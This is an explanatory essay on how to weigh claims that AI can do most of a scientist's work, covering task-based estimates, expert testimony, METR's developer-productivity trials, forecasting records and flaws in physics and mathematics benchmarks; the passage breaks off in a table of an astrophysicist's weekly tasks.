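Tasks score higher if they suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and developers adjust it towards the attempts that scored well. This training works best where software can check the answer or simulate the outcome quickly. A task's suitability for it correlates with the task's capability score at 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is 0.69 for purely mental work and −0.57 for physical work.

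Usage data give the scores some independent support. Scientists use Claude for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks two to four times as much as expected from the hours they spend on them, and hardly at all for the lowest-scoring fifth. However, they may also be choosing tasks based on Claude's reputation for doing them well, which might be inaccurate.

The scores are still much weaker evidence of what AI can do than a test would be. In a test, an AI does the analysis and an expert checks it. Here, one language model only reads a short description of the analysis and predicts how well AI would do it, based on what people had written about AI before the model was trained. A description such as "interpret anomalous results" also leaves out most of what makes the task hard. And if language models supplied both the capability scores and the ratings for reinforcement learning, part of the 0.78 may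 come from the models having learned a popular theory about AI and used it for both.

Ranking tasks by how well AI does them also doesn't show whether it does any of them well enough. A ranking can show that AI is better at plotting than at designing a study, but the order would be the same if AI did both superbly or both badly.

Anthropic needed scientists' opinions to convert the ranks into hours. Its survey offered them five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which Anthropic treated as AI taking over 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the human hours. It then matched the levels to tasks according to the tasks' scores. It estimated that current AI, if everyone adopted it, could take over 27 to 52 per cent of the researcher hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38 per cent.

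A professor's estimate of 90 per cent and a study's figure of 38 per cent could both be right about the same week, if the first is the share of tasks AI can do under supervision and the second is the share of hours it takes over. The two shares differ because supervision takes time. If AI could do all of a scientist's tasks while she spent half her usual hours steering and checking it, the first share would be 100 per cent and the second 50 per cent.

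新智元 translates the median into nearly two days of a five-day working week. This is a mistake, because the 38 per cent applies only to research hours, which in the study average 36.6 per cent of working time. The AI would therefore take over about 14 per cent of the week, or roughly two thirds of a day. It might save more by helping with lectures and referee reports, but the estimate doesn't cover those.

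### The highest possible share

If AI could do every task that doesn't require hands, the limit would be the amount of physical work, which varies widely between fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that physical activities take about 40 per cent of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. 新智元 gives 38 to 41 per cent for the laboratory fields, including agriculture and biomedicine, and about 4 per cent for most others. These figures are best read as shares of research time rather than of the whole working week, since all research together takes less than 40 per cent of the average week.

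For a laboratory biologist, then, the highest possible share is about 60 per cent of research hours. For a mathematician, it is 96 per cent if physical work takes up the 4 per cent of hours typical of desk-based fields, and it may be higher, because proving theorems seems to involve little physical work.

| What AI could do at most | Mathematician | Laboratory biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intellectual research hours | 100% | 100% |
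| Share of all research hours | 96% | 60% |
| Share of all working hours, counting research only | 35% | 22% |

The last row uses the average split between research and other work for both people, and gives AI no credit for teaching or reviewing. It is there mainly to warn that the same imagined AI, which can do everything except handle objects, does either 100 per cent or 22 per cent of a biologist's work, depending on what work the denominator includes.

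The top row shows why a biologist can't dismiss the professor's claim about intellectual work just by pointing to lab work. If AI did 90 per cent of the intellectual hours in both fields, it would do 86 per cent of the mathematician's research hours and 54 per cent of the biologist's, so the same claim sounds much less dramatic in biology. The effect on the pace of research has to be calculated separately. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, output rises about fifteenfold in mathematics but only three- or fourfold in the laboratory sciences.

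These ceilings are rough estimates, despite the decimals. The head of a large biology group may not have done lab work in years, so her ceiling is close to the mathematician's, while her doctoral students' could be well below 60 per cent. An automated laboratory would raise the ceiling for all of them. A law requiring a licensed person to approve procedures planned by an AI could lower it.

Physical and mental work are also difficult to separate at the bench. A student who notices that a cell culture looks slightly cloudy and throws it out is using her eyes, hands and experience at once, but a database has to file the task under one heading. If that heading is "physical", the intellectual part of the job shrinks and AI's share of that part looks larger. The divide is still real. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that the Google and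 MIT study also found AI to be less help in the laboratory.

Any list compiled from past research also has a gap, because AI has created new tasks. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that they now spend substantial time verifying what AI produces. Few papers written before 2023 describe that task, because hardly anyone had to do it. A ceiling that assumes every old task disappears without adding new ones is too high for as long as people have to check AI's work.

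### The radiologists who kept their jobs

People who doubt that AI will replace a profession often mention radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than they were within five years, or perhaps ten. Althoff told Carr that ten years later there are more radiologists, "and they're more productive". He said this is because AI automates only "a small slice" of what a radiologist does.

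Hinton was thinking of reading scans, the task where software has made the most progress. Programs can flag a suspected brain bleed, measure a nodule or move an urgent case up the queue. But a radiologist also advises other doctors on which scan to order, compares the images with the patient's history, performs biopsies and signs a report for which she is legally responsible. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, though his forecast had been widely repeated as one about the whole job.

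The same mistake is easy to make with scientists. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks on a list, a university may still need more than a tenth of its scientists, because the remaining work needs doing and may soon increase. A university might also keep all its scientists even if the 90 per cent figure is right. The number of radiologists depends on demand, law and money as well as on what the software can do, so finding out whether AI can read scans requires testing it on scans.

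The comparison with radiology is weakest on how much of the job AI can do. Each radiology program of the 2010s did one narrow task, such as looking for a particular abnormality in a particular kind of image. An LLM agent can write code, run the analysis, search the literature and draft the paper. These separate tasks together fill a large part of a desk-based scientist's research time. Althoff's "small slice" may be right for radiologists, but his own study puts the median for researchers at 38 per cent of research hours.

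Radiologists also have legal protection that mathematicians lack, since a hospital generally needs a qualified doctor to sign the report, whatever the software finds, and nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem. A biologist running a clinical trial is much closer to the radiologist's position, because patients, regulators and a lot of physical work come between the AI's answer and the result. Radiology is therefore a better guide to the future of the biologist's job than to the future of a mathematician's or a theoretical astrophysicist's.

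## Decide how much the expert's word is worth

A list of tasks is only as good as the grades on it, and the grades usually come from scientists' impressions. Anthropic needed survey answers to reach its estimate of 38 per cent, and the Princeton professor's 90 per cent seems to have rested on impressions alone. Scientists know their own jobs better than outsiders do, so their word is evidence. How strong it is depends on the answers to a few questions:

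- Did the speaker use the system on their own work, or watch somebody else use it?
- Did they count the failures?
- Did anyone measure anything, such as hours or errors?
- Does the speaker gain if people believe the claim, or if they reject it?
- Do we have the speaker's own words?

### Hearsay, demonstrations and interests

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Writers still repeat the line as an example of hype, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky had denied it at the time and later called it "made up". The Life article also described Shakey, a Stanford robot, hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said the reporter had never seen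 a demonstration. The 90 per cent figure also reached the public secondhand, so it deserves some of the same caution.

Even a real demonstration can mislead, because the person giving it chooses the problem. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, when it was growing explosively. A few years later the problems looked harder, and the methods that had worked in "simple demonstrations" didn't work on larger problems. Scientists who use a system on their own work can't choose only the problems that suit it.

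Experts can still forget the tasks that the AI got wrong. Few people keep a log of every task they give an AI, including the ones they give up on and do themselves. Without a log, one spectacular success is easier to remember than a dozen wasted afternoons. Baker's post was more informative than most because he also reported failures.

An expert's interest in a claim is a reason to discount it, but seldom to ignore it. AI companies profit when people believe in their products, but their staff also have the most experience with the newest models. One remedy is to let outsiders check the claims. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice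 the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

That is better than taking the company's word, but readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had negotiated the right to disclose this.

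Company records don't rely on anyone's memory, but they need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presented it as a personal opinion and noted that some colleagues disagree.

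People can also gain from denying that AI is any good. A scientist may have spent twenty years acquiring a skill that a model now provides for a few dollars, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Testimony is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest, as the Fields medallists' declaration did.

### Ten people at one demonstration

Suppose ten scientists watch an agent reduce a set of telescope data in a few minutes, and all ten come away convinced that it can do most of their work. They can reliably report what they saw, but their shared conclusion is worth little more than one scientist's opinion because they all watched the same presenter do the same run on the same data. If the presenter had tried fifty data sets and shown only the one that worked, all ten would have been misled. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each had spent a month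 using the agent on their own data, since it is unlikely that all ten would have been lucky.

Experts can also come to share a view without seeing a demonstration. When Muehlhauser examined a collection of published AI forecasts, about 70 per cent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or the people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many points on a chart of such forecasts may therefore represent one idea repeated among friends rather than separate opinions. The scientists who agreed in Princeton were colleagues too, though some had used the tools themselves.

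### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

The best evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their work is a METR trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average.

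A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. Those who could were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best systems available between February and June 2025. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers work out like this:

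| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19 per cent slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them 20 per cent faster. The study had so few participants that the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent), but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from what they believed. The two groups of experts agreed almost perfectly with each other and were further off than the programmers.

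The programmers recorded the time for each task themselves, but none of them did the same task both with and without AI. To notice that AI had slowed her down on a particular bug, a programmer would have had to know how long that bug would have taken without it.

Psychologists have since found a similar error in much simpler work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 people in total, in which participants overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) studied 1,237 people and found that AI made no difference to how long the tasks took. Participants accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but expected to be much faster with AI. They didn't make this mistake when they imagined help from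 another person. They also reported less effort with AI, so they may have assumed that work that felt easier was also quicker. Spell-checking is very different from astrophysics, however, and a scientist is less likely to misjudge whether a calculation took an afternoon or a month.

The METR trial casts more doubt on experts' estimates of time saved than on their judgments of the work itself. The programmers misjudged time, but nothing suggests that they misjudged the code, most of which other programmers also reviewed. So a physicist's word is worth a good deal when she says that a model's derivation is correct, but much less when she says that the model saved her 40 per cent of her week. The professor's claim was about what AI can do, which the trial didn't test. But anyone who turns his 90 per cent into a share of hours has to compare how long the work takes with and without AI, which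 is the comparison the programmers got wrong.

### What METR found next

The slowdown result is now out of date. Becker and colleagues thought much of the slowdown was specific to the setting and warned that later models might well speed up the same people. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they didn't trust the trial's data.

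The new trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for the ten programmers returning from the first trial and by 4 per cent for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 per cent slowdown.

By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the cases in which AI helped most. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR concluded that programmers were probably getting a larger speed-up by early 2026, but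 that its data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, an interactive dashboard for their data might take a week to build by hand but be worth less than a week of research.

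Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

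In November METR tried a design that doesn't rely on people's opinions or let them choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and it didn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. But it suggests that an estimate of AI's usefulness from early 2026 was out of date by the autumn.

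### Forecasters who expected too little

Readers can't simply mark down whatever experts say about AI, because forecasters have recently underestimated its progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

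| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
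| Todd, on the same panel | 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has something to gain from this conclusion. But he also reports his own misses, including a forecast that AI had a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, but they underestimated how well it would do on set problems and how much people would pay for it. Those two errors are relevant to the 90 per cent claim, but they don't cover a whole job.

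Many have since changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, found that both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

Individual records are mixed as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* scored him correct. But according to Todd, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* scored this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines isn't a relevant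 measure. A reader couldn't have judged which of these predictions to believe from either man's general attitude to AI.

### Simon's prediction

Herbert Simon, another of AI's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". This is probably the field's most famous failed prediction. Muehlhauser read it in context and found it less extreme than it sounds. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, in jobs that depend on dealing with others face to face, and in some problem-solving that nobody could reduce to a routine. He distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do, and that distinction also matters for scientists. The prediction still failed, because by 1980 machines couldn't do most human work at any cost.

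Simon's fellow computer scientists were more divided than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers, which Muehlhauser also cites, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. We remember Simon's prediction because it was striking, and the 90 per cent figure spread for the same reason. Professors who might have given a qualified estimate of perhaps a third didn't make the news.

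Simon's record is a weak reason to discount every claim about AI, because experts have also predicted progress too late. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was 2054, which was 28 years too late.

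### Claims about the present

Claims about the present should be safer than forecasts, because the speaker doesn't have to guess what people will invent, but vague ones may seem to have a good record simply because nothing can refute them. Simon's 1957 talk, which he wrote with Allen Newell, contains both a forecast and a vague claim about the present. The Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes the talk's claim that "there are now in the world machines that think", and that also learn and create. The chess prediction had a deadline, so everyone could see it fail, but nobody can judge the claim about thinking machines without first deciding what "think" means.

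Precise claims can also be wrong. The programmers in METR's trial were mistaken about whether AI had helped them, even though they were describing work they had just finished.

The safest claims describe a particular result that other people can examine. Gowers published an account of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had proved, so mathematicians could read the argument and judge whether it was worth a chapter of a thesis. An estimate of how much of a whole job AI can do is much harder to get right. The professor would have had to recall all his tasks, including the dull ones, and then grade and weigh each one.

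### How far a statement should move a reader

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much testimony should change her mind. Suppose she thinks the 90 per cent claim, in the version that specifies the system, the hours and the supervision, has a 20 per cent chance of being true. She then hears a senior scientist make the claim. The numbers in this example are invented.

She thinks that if the claim is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that he would make it. If it is false, there is still a 20 per cent chance, because he may be overenthusiastic or have forgotten the failures. So the statement is three times as likely if the claim is true. The rule is easiest to use with odds, and a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4:

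new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

= 1/4 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or 43 per cent. Hearing from one expert has roughly doubled her confidence, but she should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

If five scientists said the same thing, each from separate experience, she would multiply her odds by three five times and reach 98 per cent. But if all five watched the same demonstration, and its success or failure decided what they would all say, their five statements together are exactly as likely as one. She should then multiply only once, which leaves her at 43 per cent.

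| What the reader hears | Multiply the odds by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 | 43% |
| Five experts with separate experience | 243 | 98% |
| Five experts who saw one demonstration | 3 | 43% |
| The same five, if four of them add a little experience of their own (a factor of 1.2 each) | 6.2 | 61% |
| One person who would probably make the claim anyway (90% if true, 75% if false) | 1.2 | 23% |
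| One expert who logged every task for a month, failures included (60% if true, 5% if false) | 12 | 75% |

Experts' opinions are usually only partly independent. Scientists in one field use the same few models and read the same posts, so even those who have never met may share a mistake about what counts as success. Multiplying by three for each scientist would soon make the reader far too confident.

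She should also ask how she came to hear the claim. If a fifth of senior scientists would make it even if it were false, a journalist who calls enough of them will find one who does. Hearing that such a scientist exists should therefore leave her estimate at about 20 per cent. She would learn more from the share of a random sample who agreed and, according to the invented numbers in the table, from a single scientist with a complete log.

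## Read benchmark scores for what they cover

A benchmark avoids two weaknesses of testimony by giving every system the same questions and counting failures in the score. But the score measures performance on those questions, while companies and reporters usually present it as a measure of a broader ability, such as reasoning or physics. Construct validity is the extent to which the score justifies that broader claim.

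GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths word problems intended to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A model earns a point if its answer exactly matches the key. A perfect score shows that the model can solve primary-school word problems, but a claim that it can reason about anything harder needs other evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a review of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure (construct validity). The review stops at 2024, and some newer science tests are better, though they have faults of their own.

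### Sampling and contamination

The questions in a test are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a convenient sample is often biased. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Competitors can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on problems with larger numbers.

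Contamination is a different problem. If a model's training data include the test's answers, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. LLMs remember a great deal of specialist literature. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. Many of the problems need formulas from particular papers, yet the two best agents solved 46 of 50 offline. The answers weren't public, so the agents probably hadn't memorised them, but a model that can reproduce formulas from specialist papers could probably reproduce a published answer too.

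Benchmark makers usually protect their tests by keeping the answers secret, but this also makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. More than 50 physicists wrote the 71 research-level challenges in a benchmark called CritPt, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When other physicists later suspected that CritPt's scores were misleading, they couldn't look up the official answers and had to derive their own.

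### Errors in the answer key

The physicists who suspected CritPt, mostly at Yale, had noticed that AI did badly on physics benchmarks but well in their colleagues' research. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) sent questions from six benchmarks to experts in the relevant subfields, who judged whether the model, the grading or the test was at fault. The experts blamed the model for 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 308 apparent errors. They found that the question or official answer was defective in 194 cases, and that the grading software had rejected a correct answer in the other 95. In one case, the software rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

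Some defects are harder to spot. One CritPt challenge was to calculate the energy of a magnetic system, but the problem didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, original score | GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61.0% | 87.2% |
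| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The first row, for Humanity's Last Exam, needs some caution because the auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They threw out 86 of 202. Removing 86 failures would by itself raise a score of 47 per cent to as much as 82 per cent. The experts had good reasons for removing them, but nobody checked the questions marked correct with the same care.

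The other two rows are stronger evidence, because the experts checked questions whether or not the model had got them right. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 audited challenges with their original wording. The earlier score, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, was 32.3 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the setup, since Ansari and colleagues ran the model themselves, with tools. Even so, the earlier score was not proof that AI couldn't do advanced physics.

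In one problem that GPT-5.6 Sol genuinely got wrong, it found the three numbers it needed on all four attempts, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to a projectile's fragments without considering that they could land at different times. An attentive supervisor might catch such slips quickly, but a system working alone would pass them on.

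### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *Physics* is a benchmark of university-level problems. In the results that *Physics* (2025) now gives, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 89.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 90.4. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a good workstation, scores 88.5. A reader might conclude that the small model is nearly as good at physics as the large ones, but on the corrected version of CritPt it scores 28 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5. (GPT-5.6 Sol had tools and Qwen didn't, which probably accounts for some of the difference.)

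Bad answer keys can produce the same effect at a much lower score. Sous, one of the Yale auditors, notes in the essay *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the uncorrected CritPt. A better model can't gain points on a question whose official answer is wrong, so a plateau at 32 per cent may be due to errors in the test rather than a limit of AI.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

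Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score was 8 per cent. *Quo Vadis?* reports that the leading models had passed 40 per cent by June 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

The rise is real, but both the early and recent scores are hard to interpret. HLE's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The same filter let through questions with wrong answers in the key, because models' answers didn't match those either. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, concluded that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Some of the 26 points that Claude Fable 5.2 missed may therefore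 be due to errors in the key. HLE's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

Each HLE question includes the information needed to answer it and has one short answer. The exam therefore tests specialist knowledge and short chains of reasoning. Scientists use both all day, but usually as part of a longer task.

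FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is closer to research. Its problems can take a specialist hours or days, and the solver has to find a method as well as apply it. By Todd's count, the best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, so the test is close to saturation. It samples an important part of a mathematician's work, but software checks only the final answer, not the proof. The solver also knows that an answer exists, which helps considerably. A research mathematician who has made no progress for a month has to decide whether the problem is hard or the conjecture is false.

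### Chemistry and biology

Much of the work in chemistry and biology doesn't end in a single number, so tests need other ways to grade it. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark from October, awards points separately for each part of an answer. Software checks structures, equations and computed values, and can recognise when two notations represent the same molecule. A language model grades explanations of mechanisms and experiments, and passes doubtful cases to people.

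Under this system, a model that gets nine out of ten derivations right earns 90 per cent of the points. That score is a reasonable measure of supervised performance, because a chemist could correct the tenth derivation. It overstates unaided performance if the steps depend on one another, because a ten-step synthesis with one impossible step produces nothing.

Other tests cover data analysis and literature work more directly. Terminal-Bench-Science gives agents research workflows from several sciences, so it samples the computing side of a biologist's or chemist's job. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists DeepResearchBench, which tests research on the web. Finding information online is part of reviewing a literature, but a biologist also has to judge which experiments to believe, often from details of the method that a paper mentions only in passing. SciCode tests scientific programming,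 and Ansari and colleagues report that its scores also rose substantially after experts corrected the benchmark.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

TheoPhysEval, the test of 50 calculations, avoids several of these faults. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, began it after giving a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and his colleagues then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to be relevant to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up.

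Some contributors sent unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that it had a new answer. One problem adapts a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to identify the relevant paper, change the equations, and write a program that handles points where the equations break down. Raju, a co-author of the original paper, needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

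The 50 problems cover eleven areas, from fluid flow and microbial ecology to quantum field theory, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result with known techniques, so they aren't great open questions. The team kept problems that AI could solve, so the set, unlike HLE, isn't biased towards the models' weaknesses. But the team recruited people they knew and favoured fields that produce definite answers.

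Each agent received one prompt per problem, with no hints, and usually had up to eight hours. The organisers supplied numerical values so that every formula became a number that could be graded automatically.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem, with web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
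| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The costs are total list prices divided by 50. They leave out the experts' time spent writing the questions and checking the answers, which would be the larger expense in real research.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post by Raju saying that GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties per cent. The organisers then gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. In several cases it replied that the mistake was in the expert's solution. Each time, the experts rechecked their calculations, found subtle errors, and arrived at Astra's answer. If those corrections account for the whole rise to 98 per cent, or 49 out of 50, the experts had got five or six of their own problems wrong.

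This check was also one-sided, because the organisers concentrated on answers that disagreed with the key. That matters less here than in a multiple-choice test. If an expert and a model both make mistakes, they are unlikely to arrive at the same long decimal unless they copied the same error from the same paper.

Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and told Kagan-Kans that it "has something to say" about nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him a free subscription, and a comment isn't necessarily a correction. Still, a test designed to measure calculation also produced evidence about another of a scientist's tasks, finding mistakes in other people's work.

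Astra failed only one problem, which was to find a simple differential equation whose solution matches a given curve. No other agent solved it, and the intended answer depends partly on wordplay on the terms in the question.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said. Researchers can keep giving AI open problems, but in his view that isn't an evaluation, presumably because nobody has an answer to compare with the AI's. The work that comes before the calculation remains to be tested. Chandra and colleagues list building a theory, asking the right question of it, and turning that question into something one can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience current agents are poor at this, though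 they say they can't put a number on it.

### What 49 out of 50 can and can't show

Fifty problems are a small sample, so Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be somewhat above or below 98 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the plausible range. Call the true rate p. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which a score of 49 or 50 would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

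50 × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p) + p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.894

The upper end is the value at which a score of 49 or less would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.9995

The interval therefore runs from about 89 per cent to almost 100. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 correct, which gives an interval of 81 to 98 per cent, so the test isn't strong evidence that Astra is better at physics.

The difference between 89 and 98 per cent matters in a long project. Suppose a paper needs ten such calculations to be correct, and errors occur independently. At 98 per cent, the AI gets all ten right 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 89.4 per cent, it gets all ten right only 33 per cent of the time.

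Even this range is probably a little too narrow. The formula assumes the problems are independent, but some of the electronic-structure problems were linked, and a single sign error caused GLM-5.3 to get several of them wrong online. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once under each condition, and a second run might have given a slightly different score.

More importantly, the interval covers only well-posed calculations with one definite answer that an expert had already found. It accounts for chance in which problems of this kind were on the test. The result would be equally compatible with a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent success rate at choosing a research topic.

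The table compares the invented astrophysicist's 40-hour week with what HLE, FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval cover, and shows how much of her job these benchmarks leave out.

| Task | Hours | Do the three tests sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write and debug analysis code | 6 | Yes, for set problems (TheoPhysEval) |
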